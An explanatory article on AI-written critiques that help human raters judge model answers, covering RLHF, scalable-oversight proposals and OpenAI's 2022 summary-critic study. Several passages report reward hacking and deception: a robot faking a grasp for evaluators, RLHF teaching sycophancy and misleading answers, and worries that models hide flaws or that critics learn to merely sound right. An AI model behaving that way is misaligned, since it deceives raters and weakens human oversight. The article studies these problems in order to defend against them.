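# Models that write critiques for human evaluators, and their use in training

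## Why human raters were offered AI help

In machine-learning research, a critique is a written comment that points out a flaw in an answer. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can critique their own answers and each other's, and since 2022 researchers have trained models, called critics, specifically to do this. The earliest critics helped people find mistakes in summaries, and OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, helped them find bugs in code. Most of these people were raters, whom AI companies pay to judge or compare model answers (papers also call them labelers, contractors or trainers). Their judgments matter because developers train models on them.

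### How human judgments train a model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its modern form comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. A contractor watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score behaviour. Training then adjusted the program to raise its score. The reward model scored everything the program did, while people gave feedback on less than 1% of it.

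Comparisons suit goals that people can recognise more easily than specify. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 pieces of feedback, which took a person less than an hour to give. A scoring formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a clumsier backflip.

To get from choices to scores, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends on the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ as follows:

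$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split, and if they differ by 1, it predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring option about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings work in much the same way.

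Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so they could produce many comparisons with little work. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt with a single number. In the last step, which involved no human labelling, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and a learning algorithm adjusted it to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version. Raters preferred the output of the smallest InstructGPT model, with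 1.3 billion parameters, to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

That is a large gain from a modest amount of human labour, but the reward model can't be a better guide than the choices it was trained on. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted about 70% of the choices made by raters whose data they had not been trained on. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers.

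### How a blind spot becomes a habit

One of the 2017 robots was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators judged from a flat video and could not see depth, so they approved this as they would a real grasp. To help the evaluators, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made distance easier to estimate.

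*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a hurried person approves of it, and whether the reward model predicts that the person will approve. Developers want correct answers, but they collect human approval, and because human time is expensive, they train on the reward model's predictions of that approval. People under time pressure overlook subtle errors and tend to approve wrong answers that are confident, flattering or long. The reward model learns these tendencies too.

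Training then amplifies raters' errors. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a correct, hedged answer or a wrong, confident one, and six raters in ten pick the confident one. By the formula above, the confident answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The core of the objective that Ouyang and colleagues used is the reward minus a constant β times the model's drift from its starting version. A model that maximises this exactly multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference between their scores. If β is 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration), the odds of the confident answer go from 1:1 to about 58:1. Real training stops short of the optimum, but a mild preference among raters can still turn into something the model does nearly every time. The same effect makes RLHF useful when raters lean towards the correct answer.

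Researchers have studied this most closely for sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user already believes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses it within the same comparison formula. The direction of drift depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's view and the learned reward, measured over the answers the model gives before RLHF. If the answers that endorse the user's view tend to have higher reward, training makes the model endorse more. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit the data and starts from the same premise, that a reward model learns the raters' bias and optimisation amplifies it.

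On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the influence of the main reward signal, according to company statements quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. Those clicks came from ordinary users, so the episode is weak evidence about paid raters, but it does show that training on quick human judgments can shape a model's habits.

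Controlled evidence is weaker. Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, attributes much of that finding to major bugs in the experimental code. When they corrected one of the experiments, the effect did not appear. Their LessWrong post of the same title does not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but these experiments do not show how strongly that incentive acts in ordinary training.

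### Scalable oversight and the proposals of 2018

White lines were enough to help raters judge a robot hand, but there is no such simple fix for a long program or a technical report, and raters' work gets harder as models improve. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper on CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to assess model output reliably. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, the study behind the summary critics, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) name three proposals from 2018 as forerunners of the idea that AI systems could help people judge such tasks.

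One approach was iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person splits a question that is too big to answer alone into smaller ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and combines the replies. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps in the next round. As long as a person with several copies does better than a single copy, the model always has a slightly stronger teacher. The paper's goal is to build up a training signal, meaning the information used in training to judge which of a model's answers were better. It gives two reasons for wanting one. The first is that AI systems could then learn new tasks. The second is safety, since a crude stand-in for what people want can produce harmful behaviour once a system optimises it hard.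 The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding distances in a graph, with a hand-written program in the person's place. They showed that the training loop can work but, as the paper acknowledges, did not test whether people can split up real tasks.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two models debate a question before a human judge. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who said the most true and useful things. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a list of every consideration about both places, because each debater has a motive to raise the one that hurts the opponent most. The method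 depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which the paper calls an empirical question. In its one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels revealed in the debate. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that earlier debates of one or two turns, on reading-comprehension questions, did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy.

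Recursive reward modeling stays closest to RLHF. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes using ordinary human feedback to train a first assistant on a task that people can judge. That assistant helps people judge the answers of a second, more capable one, which helps them judge a third, and so on. If the goal is a model that writes fantasy novels, earlier models might summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose, so that a person can grade the book without reading all of it. Leike and colleagues also suggest having one model propose how to divide up an evaluation and another criticise the proposal for what it leaves out. They leave open whether small errors by one assistant grow into larger ones in the next.

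Saunders and colleagues state the assumption that later work on critics took from these proposals: judging the assistant's contribution must be easier than judging the original answer. For example, verifying a bug is easier than finding one. An answer is good if no valid objection to it exists, so a person working alone would have to think of every possible objection to be sure. If a critic searches for objections and presents the strongest one it finds, the person has only that one to check. Recursive reward modeling and debate depend directly on this assumption. Amplification depends on a related one, that people can split a problem into parts and combine the results even when they cannot solve the whole.

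Judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. Leike and colleagues concede that it may be no easier for a yes-or-no question, though they think the advantage returns once the model must also explain its answer. Irving and colleagues point out that a flaw can be too hard for the judge to assess even after someone has named it, and that the criticism can itself be flawed. In a debate the opponent can reply to the criticism, but a rater who sees a single critique has to work out alone whether it is right.

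### One critique, two routes

Suppose a model writes a function that averages a list of numbers, and a critic comments that it will fail on an empty list because it divides by zero. A human rater who sees this comment can run the function on an empty list, watch it crash and rank another answer higher. The reward model then trains on that ranking, and RLHF proceeds as usual. The rater could also reject the comment, for instance if the task guaranteed that the list would never be empty.

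On the second route, a program turns the comment into a score and no person reads it. A developer can give a model the function and the comment, ask whether the function has a flaw, and compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Saunders and colleagues compute scores of this type as Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]). If "yes" gets 0.72 and "no" gets 0.08, the score is 0.9, and the developer could set the reward to one minus that, or 0.1. Training then steers the model that wrote the function away from writing similar ones. The loop can run over millions of answers without paying raters. But if the critic reports a bug that does not exist, the false report lowers the reward just as a true one would, and no rater is there to reject it.

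Both routes end in training, and the 2018 papers already allowed for the second. Irving and colleagues wrote that, since human time is expensive, a model trained to predict the judge could decide most debates, and they proposed checking it by showing the same debates to people. Amplification similarly included a model that imitated the human expert. Both models were to learn from people, which ties them to human judgment more firmly than a score that comes only from models.

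Critics were built to support human judgment, but they may have become mainly tools for training. Three tests help to determine whether this happened with a particular critic.

1. Who reads the critique? It may be a rater about to record a judgment, a programmer deciding whether to accept a change, or only another program.
2. What does training push the critic to maximise? McAleese and colleagues rewarded CriticGPT for critiques that a reward model predicted raters would rank highly, which ties the critic to human opinion, blind spots included. A developer could instead reward a critic when its verdict matches a known correct answer, or when another model uses its comments to write a better one.
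3. Where do the researchers measure the gain? They can count how many real flaws people find, and how often people are misled, with the critic's help and without it. Or they can report how well a model performs after training on the critic's scores, a number that can rise without any person having judged anything better.

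## The 2022 experiment: critiques that helped people judge summaries

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI published the first full study of whether model-written critiques help people judge a model's answers. They trained a language model to criticise summaries, showed its critiques to only some raters, and counted the flaws each group found. This critic was closely tied to human judgment on all three of the tests above. Raters read its critiques, it learned by imitating critiques that people had written, and the researchers measured how many more flaws people found with its help.

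### The task and the data

Topic-based summarization means summarizing what a passage says about one topic. One question in the dataset is "Summarize the tension in the story", and another asks what an article says about the reliability of earthquake predictions. OpenAI's raters, hourly contractors who were fluent in English and mostly native speakers, wrote the questions and the first summaries. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and other web articles, mostly news. Raters wrote one to eight questions about each passage and answered each in a paragraph at most, producing over 6,000 questions on over 2,000 passages. Each question had to take more than a keyword search to answer and cover something important that a general summary of the passage would omit. Raters usually added one question about a topic that the passage did not cover, where the correct response was to give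 no answer.

The researchers then trained a first model on these summaries, had it answer questions, and asked raters to criticise its answers. Each critique had to name a single, specific flaw, so "This answer could be better" did not qualify. Raters graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade about twice as serious as the one below. They also recorded whether the answer left something out, got something wrong or read badly. If a rater had nothing to criticise, the researchers counted the answer as flawless. In a last round, raters read eight to sixteen model-written critiques of an answer and marked the ones that were valid and helpful.

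A single model learned five tasks from this data. Saunders and colleagues illustrate them with a short story about a quiet king who gives no orders and does every job himself. The narrator ends up thanking "king Steve. Minecraft Steve", but the model's summary of the setting described a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the story takes place in a video game.

| Task | What the model receives | What it produces | Minecraft example | Human examples in training |
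|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Passage and question | A summary | A medieval kingdom with an active king | 6,235 |
| Say whether an answer is flawed | The above and an answer | Yes or no | Yes | 31,279 |
| Critique | The same | One flaw | The summary should say that the setting is a video game | 15,277 |
| Judge a critique | The above and a critique | Yes or no | Yes, the critique is helpful | 41,724 |
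| Refine | An answer, with or without a critique | A better answer | A medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft | 14,323 |

A rater who had missed the reference could confirm the critique in seconds by searching the passage for the word "Minecraft", but deciding how much the omission matters takes more judgment.

The model started as a general language model, already trained to predict the next word across a large body of text, and learned all five tasks by imitating what the raters had written. Each critique example was one continuous text containing the passage, the question, the answer and the critique, in that order. Training scored the model only on the part the rater had written, so it learned to write the critique and not to copy the flawed answer. Training made one pass through the data and used no reward model.

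Saunders and colleagues trained one model on all the tasks, including writing answers and criticising them, because a separate, weaker critic might lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake. They expected a single model to be able to use whatever it had learned about answering when it wrote critiques. They repeated the training with five starting models of different capability and used the best one to help raters.

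The researchers could also use the yes-or-no tasks to rank critiques. They applied the formula given earlier to the question of whether a critique was valid and helpful, and called the result the helpfulness score.

### The assistance experiment

For the main experiment, the researchers picked passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. They chose passages longer than those in the training data because they wanted the help to have a larger effect. Each question came with three answers. The best model wrote one, and a rater wrote the other two, an honest one and a deliberately misleading one with a flaw that would be hard to detect. Other raters judged each answer with or without the model's help, which makes six conditions. Six raters worked on every question, one in each condition, and none had seen the passage before.

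The researchers asked raters to write as many different critiques of the summary as they could think of, grade how serious each was, and rate the summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect. Raters were to read only as much of the passage as they needed. They had no time limit, and the researchers asked them to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time.

Raters with help also saw up to eight distinct critiques from the model. The researchers varied these by generating them at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. The critiques appeared in order of helpfulness score, with the score beside each one. Raters could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it. The model had to produce critiques even for perfect summaries, so raters had to reject some of the critiques. Saunders and colleagues accepted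 this because a critic can be useful without always being right, though too many invalid critiques would waste raters' time.

An earlier trial had suggested that raters find more flaws when they see more model critiques. They found an average of 0.74 flaws per answer with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. The time they took barely changed, at 6.3 minutes with no critiques, 5.8 with four and 6.3 with eight.

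In the main experiment, raters with help found about 50% more flaws, and they found more in all three kinds of answer. The gain was largest for minor flaws and omissions, but they also found more major and critical flaws and more factual errors. They took slightly longer, about one extra minute for each extra critique, because they had more to write.

Raters found something to criticise in 54% of model-written answers without help and in 78% with help from model critiques, which also lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9. With help, raters also caught mistakes in honest human answers. In one story, the narrator looks for a missing coworker named Mike, and an honest human summary placed the search at a "court". A rater without help gave the summary 7 out of 7. A rater with help adopted a model critique pointing out that Mike and the narrator worked at a golf course, and gave it 5.

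Raters with help took most of their critiques directly from the model and edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as raters without help found in total. Since they gave about 50% more critiques overall, they must have written only about half as many of their own as the other group. That may be harmless, because the model had often already named the flaws they would have written about. It could also mean that some raters stopped looking and picked from the list.

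### Why the researchers planted flaws

A rise in the number of critiques could therefore mean that the critic helped raters find real errors, or that it persuaded them to accept plausible but wrong complaints about good summaries. In either case, raters would add critiques and lower their ratings. Persuasion was a real possibility because raters saw a ranked list of objections with a confidence score next to each and could accept one with a click.

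The misleading summaries solved part of this problem. The rater who wrote each one knew where the flaw was and usually wrote a single critique describing it. After the other raters had finished, the writer checked whether any of their critiques named the planted flaw, so a wrong critique did not count, however convincing it was.

For example, one question was about the duties of Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office and Ministry of Internal Affairs. The honest answer included the prevention of offences by the police service and ministry staff. In the misleading version, the author changed the police service to "the judges". A rater without help wrote two critiques about missing responsibilities and did not mention the judges. A rater with help adopted a model critique that described this error.

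Across the experiment, raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% of the time without it. That is an increase of two-thirds, though the paper's introduction gives it as 50%. Each percentage has a standard error of 5 points. If the two errors are independent, the 18-point gap is about two and a half times its own standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 32 points.

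The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each of the other raters' critiques was valid. They accepted 71% of the critiques from raters with help and 73% of those from raters without it, so the extra critiques were about as reliable as the ones people found unaided. Help raised the number of valid critiques per answer from 0.62 to 0.96.

Because the share of valid critiques stayed level, the number of invalid ones rose too. Dividing 0.62 by 73% and 0.96 by 71% gives about 0.85 critiques per answer without help and 1.35 with it, of which roughly 0.23 and 0.39 were invalid. If a developer uses the ratings for training, each invalid critique can lower a good answer's rating. The check also covered only answers that contained a flaw, so it can't show how often the critic led raters to fault a sound summary, which Saunders and colleagues list among the open problems. The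 rise from 54% to 78% on model answers is therefore weaker evidence than the result on planted flaws.

William Saunders, the study's first author, came up with the idea of planting flaws, according to co-author Jan Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023). Leike, who was also first author of the 2018 proposal for recursive reward modeling, explained in the talk why he thought the idea would be useful well beyond summaries. A good test of AI help needs a realistic task that people can't judge unaided, but it also needs a way to know the right judgment, which nobody can supply if people can't judge the task. Researchers can get around this by damaging an answer on purpose, because they only need to know that the changed version is worse, not whether the original was good.

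Leike compared this method with sandwiching, in which non-experts use AI help on a task and experts then check how well they did. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he said that experts are sometimes wrong, and that they disagree too much on tasks like AI alignment research to supply an answer key. His team had also tried giving non-programmers an assistant for finding problems in code, but they didn't know what to ask it. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objected that planted flaws don't remove the difficulty completely, since someone still has to tell a real flaw from something that only looks like one. Leike replied that a person can check the explanation of why the changed version is worse, which is much easier than finding the flaw, but he agreed that this isn't strictly ground truth.

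People may plant flaws that are too easy to find, as Leike conceded in the talk. If an AI system plants them, another AI system may learn to recognise what planted flaws usually look like, which would inflate the result. An audience member raised a similar worry, that evaluators might detect the change itself and not the damage it did. The 2022 data also seem to have the opposite problem, because some planted flaws were debatable. One misleading summary of the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury differed from the honest version only by leaving out a closing sentence saying there were almost 50 responsibilities in all. The summary's writer graded this as a major flaw. Neither the rater with help nor the one without it mentioned the omission, and the one with help adopted a critique on another point that had a helpfulness score of just 0.04.

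Filan's larger worry was that a critic might learn to write critiques that merely sound good to people. Over several rounds of training, raters who use it would get better at spotting things that sound like problems, and the next critic would learn from those raters. Leike called this a valid concern and suggested testing for it by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the oversight method catches it. The 2022 critic was less exposed to this problem because it was trained to imitate human critiques and was not rewarded for raters' approval. The concern applies more directly to CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues trained with RLHF.

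### How far the result reaches

People need at most about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries. Saunders and colleagues count this as a limitation, since help can't add much to a task people can already do, and success on an easy task might not carry over to harder ones. But in a December 2022 essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called the 50% gain "a surprisingly strong result" because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. The result made him considerably more optimistic about recursive reward modeling.

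Raters without help missed 73% of the planted flaws, even though they had the passage in front of them and no time limit. They could surely have seen that a passage about a ministry didn't mention judges, but they probably hadn't read closely enough, since the instructions told them to read only what they needed. If so, the critic mostly made up for lapses of attention. That is valuable, because raters in ordinary RLHF also work quickly, but it is less encouraging for scalable oversight, which is about answers that people can't judge even when they pay full attention.

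The critic's training makes this reading more likely. Its training data came from the same pool of raters that it later helped, and Saunders and colleagues describe the result as using the model to make those raters more careful. They add that a model trained only by imitation is unlikely to write a critique that no rater would have written. Other raters found the critic's critiques less helpful than human ones, but more helpful than those of InstructGPT-style models. A critic can therefore be useful without being better than the people it assists. But if every rater in the pool overlooks a certain kind of error, the critic probably will too. The planted flaws would not reveal this, because raters from the same pool wrote them and judged the critiques.

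Summaries have no answer key either, so the researchers had to rely on raters throughout. When raters ranked critiques against each other, they agreed about 75% of the time, which was no better than when they ranked answers. This is some evidence, at least for summaries, against the assumption that judging a critique is easier than judging the answer. It isn't conclusive, because two raters can agree that both critiques are correct and still disagree about which one matters more.

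Individual judgments could also be careless. In one published sample, the summary had soldiers taking away a girl's mother, but in the story they took her father. The assisted rater adopted the model's correction and graded the flaw as critical, yet gave the summary 7 out of 7.

Many of the extra critiques were minor. One summary mentioned that a woman named Noël Oakeshott had four children, and the model gave a helpfulness score of 0.95 to the complaint that the summary should have listed their names. The rater who checked the complaint agreed that it was helpful, but almost any summary leaves out something a reader could ask for. Saunders and colleagues note that for subjective tasks it may be impossible to write an answer that nobody can fault. They suggest that a strong critic could still be useful for such tasks, since raters could choose the complaints they care about without having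 to find them all.

They also warn that on some questions a critique may be no easier to judge than the answer. For example, evaluating a proposal to solve climate change may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predicting the effects of climate change.

The researchers first tested whether critiques helped raters compare answers, which is the judgment RLHF mainly uses. They treated the combined verdict of five unassisted raters as correct and measured whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a statistically significant improvement. The model's critiques produced only a small one that could have been due to chance, though raters did make their comparisons faster. Measuring an effect this way took far more labelling, so the researchers dropped the comparisons and asked raters to find flaws instead.

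A former colleague of the team reviewed the study in an Alignment Forum post, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, which has the same title as OpenAI's summary. The reviewer calls the study probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic domain, but describes the help as slight. The reviewer considers the planted flaws the cleanest evidence and finds the control for time not very satisfying. The clearest test, in the reviewer's view, would have been whether help makes people's evaluations faster and more accurate, judged against those of careful readers, but measuring effects this small would have taken an enormous amount of human time.

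Saunders and colleagues also did not train a model on the assisted judgments, leaving that as a next step. They regarded the experiment as a preliminary check on the simplest version of recursive reward modeling, with a critic as the only assistant. If help produces better judgments, it should also produce a better training signal. OpenAI's summary of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), describes the company's hope of eventually building assistants that could do all the cognitive labour of evaluation, so that people could concentrate on communicating their preferences.

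## What the 2022 models did with their own critiques

Saunders and colleagues showed the model's critiques to raters and also had the model use them to improve its own summaries. A rater may spend several minutes comparing two answers, but the model is then trained only on which one the rater preferred. A written comment also indicates what to change, so the researchers considered teaching models through comments very promising.

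### Rewriting with and without a critique

The model could refine an answer in two ways. In conditional refinement, it revises the answer to address a given critique. In direct refinement, it tries to write a better answer without a critique. The model learned both kinds of refinement from raters, who had revised answers as they criticised them. The researchers left the critique out of half of these training examples.

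Some critiques are more useful than others, so the researchers also tried best-of-N sampling, which means generating N outputs and keeping the one with the best score. The model wrote eight critiques of a summary, then refined the summary using the critique with the highest helpfulness score. For direct refinement, the model wrote eight new versions, and the researchers kept the best one as judged by critiqueability, the probability the model assigns to an answer having a flaw.

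For the Minecraft story, a randomly sampled critique noted that the kingdom was in Minecraft, and the model added this to its summary. The best-of-8 critique asked for a mention of the video game, and the new summary described "a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft". Direct refinement, which uses no critique, kept the old summary and added a final sentence saying that the story is set in a video game. The model could therefore supply the missing fact without a critique, but did not fit it in as well.

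Raters then compared the new versions with the originals. The researchers kept the original if it had the better critiqueability score, so that the model would not have to rewrite a perfect summary. Large models clearly improved their answers with both direct and conditional refinement, while small models gained little or nothing. Without the option to keep the original, small models did exceptionally badly at conditional refinement. Conditional refinement beat direct refinement only when the researchers selected the critiques by best-of-N. Choosing from more critiques seemed to help, although the results were noisy.

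The gains were modest, with a win rate that the Alignment Forum reviewer put at about 60%, where 50% would mean no improvement. The reviewer thought this small enough that something other than the quality of the critiques might explain it. Judging by the published samples, length could be part of the explanation. In eight of the ten, refinement mostly added a detail to the original summary, and hurried raters tend to favour longer answers. One summary said that people and love are like parallel lines because they never meet. The refined version added that they cross briefly and then drift apart forever, which is a contradiction, but a rater still ranked it above the original. Another summary wrongly gave Chinese descent as the reason a woman named Beverly Duan had donated to charity in China, and refinement corrected this to say that the article gives no reason. All ten samples come from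 cases where a rater preferred every refinement to the original, so they show the method at its best.

### Whether critiques were worth their cost

Best-of-8 also works without refinement if the model writes eight summaries from scratch and keeps the one with the best critiqueability score. This takes roughly as much computation as writing eight critiques and refining once, and Saunders and colleagues found the two methods about equally good. They were mildly surprised that refinement did as well, because it sometimes has to start from a poor answer. Writing eight direct refinements and keeping the best looked stronger than refining with critiques. One possible reason is that this method scores the finished summaries, while the critique method scores only the critiques, before the summary is revised.

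Researchers have since compared similar methods on mathematics problems, and they still disagreed in 2026. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested small open models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It compared each method with asking the question several times and keeping the most common answer, using the same amount of generated text. No method reliably beat this simple alternative. Models that inspected their own work did worse than it in all 18 comparisons. The difference was reliable in ten of these, but only two passed a strict correction for the 36 comparisons run in total. Having the model pick the best of its own eight answers was 8 to 11 percentage points worse than choosing the most common answer at the smallest size, but only 1 to 2 points worse at the largest. The gap for rewriting did not close in the same way, and was still 3.6 to 10.1 points at 7 billion parameters.

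Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, reported the opposite. Their method samples eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of critique and correction, and takes a vote. On a set of competition problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 58.0% accuracy with this method, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrefined solutions. But the method uses much more computation, because each round has three steps and every solution therefore takes 13 passes through the model instead of one. When Bilal and colleagues removed only the critique step, accuracy was still 55.6%, so nearly all of the gain came from the other steps. This resembles the 2022 result for direct refinement.

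Voting works for mathematics because many solutions end in the same number, but it would not work for summaries because no two are identical. Mirzaei's result therefore does not settle the question for the 2022 task, and he did not test frontier models. *RefineBench* (2025) is broader, with 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Most models gained little from refining their answers over five turns without feedback, but most improved considerably when told what was wrong. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, also had trouble with repeated refinement because they kept returning to points they had already addressed. Models often seem to find it harder to spot a flaw than to fix it, which is why the quality of the critique matters.

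### Larger models wrote harder answers to fault

A critic stays useful only if it keeps up with the model it criticises. A model may not be able to find flaws in its own answers, since it might have avoided any flaw it could recognise, but recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it. As models improve, their mistakes become fewer and subtler, but they may also become better critics.

The researchers ranked the five versions of the model by how well each predicted what raters had written, because the versions had different pre-training data and their parameter counts were not comparable. The share of answers in which raters found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the strongest. The researchers then had the versions criticise each other's answers, and raters judged whether the critiques were helpful. Answers from stronger models were harder for every critic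 to criticise helpfully, but stronger critics did better on all answers. When each model criticised its own answers, the share of helpful critiques rose with the strength of the model. This held even when the researchers counted only answers in which raters had found a flaw themselves, so the result did not depend on raters missing more flaws in the better answers.

This trend is encouraging for scalable oversight because it suggests raters might get better help as answers get harder to check. But Saunders and colleagues found less consistent results on simpler artificial tasks, saw no strong reason to believe the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would survive reinforcement learning. Both the answers and the critiques came from models trained only to imitate people. Training the answering model to raise a score might teach it to hide flaws faster than the critic learns to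 find them. Raters also called some trivial critiques helpful, such as a correction of "principals" to "principles", so the trend doesn't show that the critic could find the worst problems in an answer.

### Detecting a flaw and explaining it

A model could be able to pick out a bad answer and still fail to explain what is wrong with it. A rater who is told only that the answer is probably bad has nothing to check. To measure the difference, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities on a common scale. They had the model write two answers to each question and looked at how good the final answer was in each of these cases:

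- Generator performance (G) is the average quality of a single answer, with no choice between the two.
- Discriminator performance (D) is the quality when the critiqueability score decides which answer to keep.
- Critique performance (C) is the quality when the model writes one critique of each answer, a person judges how serious a flaw each critique has shown, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

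On the artificial tasks, a hand-written program replaced the person. The gap between G and D shows how much the model's own yes-or-no judgment can improve its answers, and the gap between G and C shows how much its critiques can. The gap between C and D matters most for oversight, because it covers flaws that the model detects when scoring an answer but does not explain in its critiques.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of a model's answers are correct. If it writes two answers to a question, both are right 36% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time, and one of each occurs 48% of the time. Choosing well only matters in the last case, so a perfect judge would reach 36 + 48 = 84% accuracy. Now suppose the critic can name a real flaw in two-thirds of wrong answers, and the person judging tosses a coin when the critic cannot. That person picks the right answer in five-sixths of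 the mixed pairs, which gives 36 + 40 = 76% accuracy.

The researchers converted accuracies into win rates against a single ordinary answer, counting a tie as half a win:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1 + \text{accuracy} - \text{accuracy}_G}{2}$$

The perfect judge has a win rate of (1 + 0.84 − 0.60) / 2 = 0.62, and the critic has a win rate of (1 + 0.76 − 0.60) / 2 = 0.58. If the model's own yes-or-no judgment were perfect, the difference of 0.04 would measure what the model can recognize but can't express in a critique. The differences look small because choosing between two answers can't raise the win rate above 0.75.

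Measured this way, both the discriminator and the critiques improved on the generator, except on tasks that the models could not do at all. The comparison between the discriminator and the critiques depended on the task:

| Task | What the critique has to name | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summaries | A flaw in the summary | Discriminator |
| 3-SAT: choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a logical formula holds | A clause that fails | Discriminator |
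| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two words in the wrong order | Critique |
| RACE: reading-comprehension questions | A wrong answer and the right one | Critique |

A model's critiques can do better than the model's own judgment, probably because the measure gives the critic some outside help. A critic can propose a flaw with little confidence, and the person or program checking it will reject it if it is wrong, while nobody corrects the discriminator. Saunders and colleagues suspected that this explains the negative gaps on the simple tasks. The positive gap on summaries is more notable because the critic fell behind even with this advantage. Showing the person eight critiques of each answer narrowed the gap but did not seem to close it.

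The researchers found no clear trend towards a smaller gap as models grew. The gap stayed about the same for summaries and may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks, but it tended to grow on RACE. OpenAI called reducing the gap an important priority for its alignment research.

The gap does not prove that a model could have explained more than it did. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the discriminator might recognise a rater's writing style and have learned that this rater's answers tend to have flaws, which would let it give a useful score without detecting any specific mistake. The measurements for summaries also relied on human verdicts about which answer was better, and the assistance experiment had shown that raters often miss flaws. If they consistently miss the same kind of flaw, the measurements can be biased.

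*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a parallel in reasoning models, with cases where a model makes an error in its working, never comments on it, and still gives a corrected final answer. The researchers isolated a signal inside the model, which they call a critique vector. Strengthening it improved the model's error detection and accuracy, and suppressing it made both worse. The experiment concerns a model's own working rather than critiques written for a rater, but it supports the idea that a model can respond to an error without putting it into words.

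### What would happen if critiques became a reward

Saunders and colleagues also used the gaps to predict what training on critiques might do. Suppose people can judge an answer only with a critic's help. If the model can sometimes write a good answer but the critic can't explain why a worse one is worse, training can't discourage the worse one. Optimising against the critic would then produce answers that look good to people without being good. To avoid this, the researchers wanted critique performance to be at least as high as generator performance.

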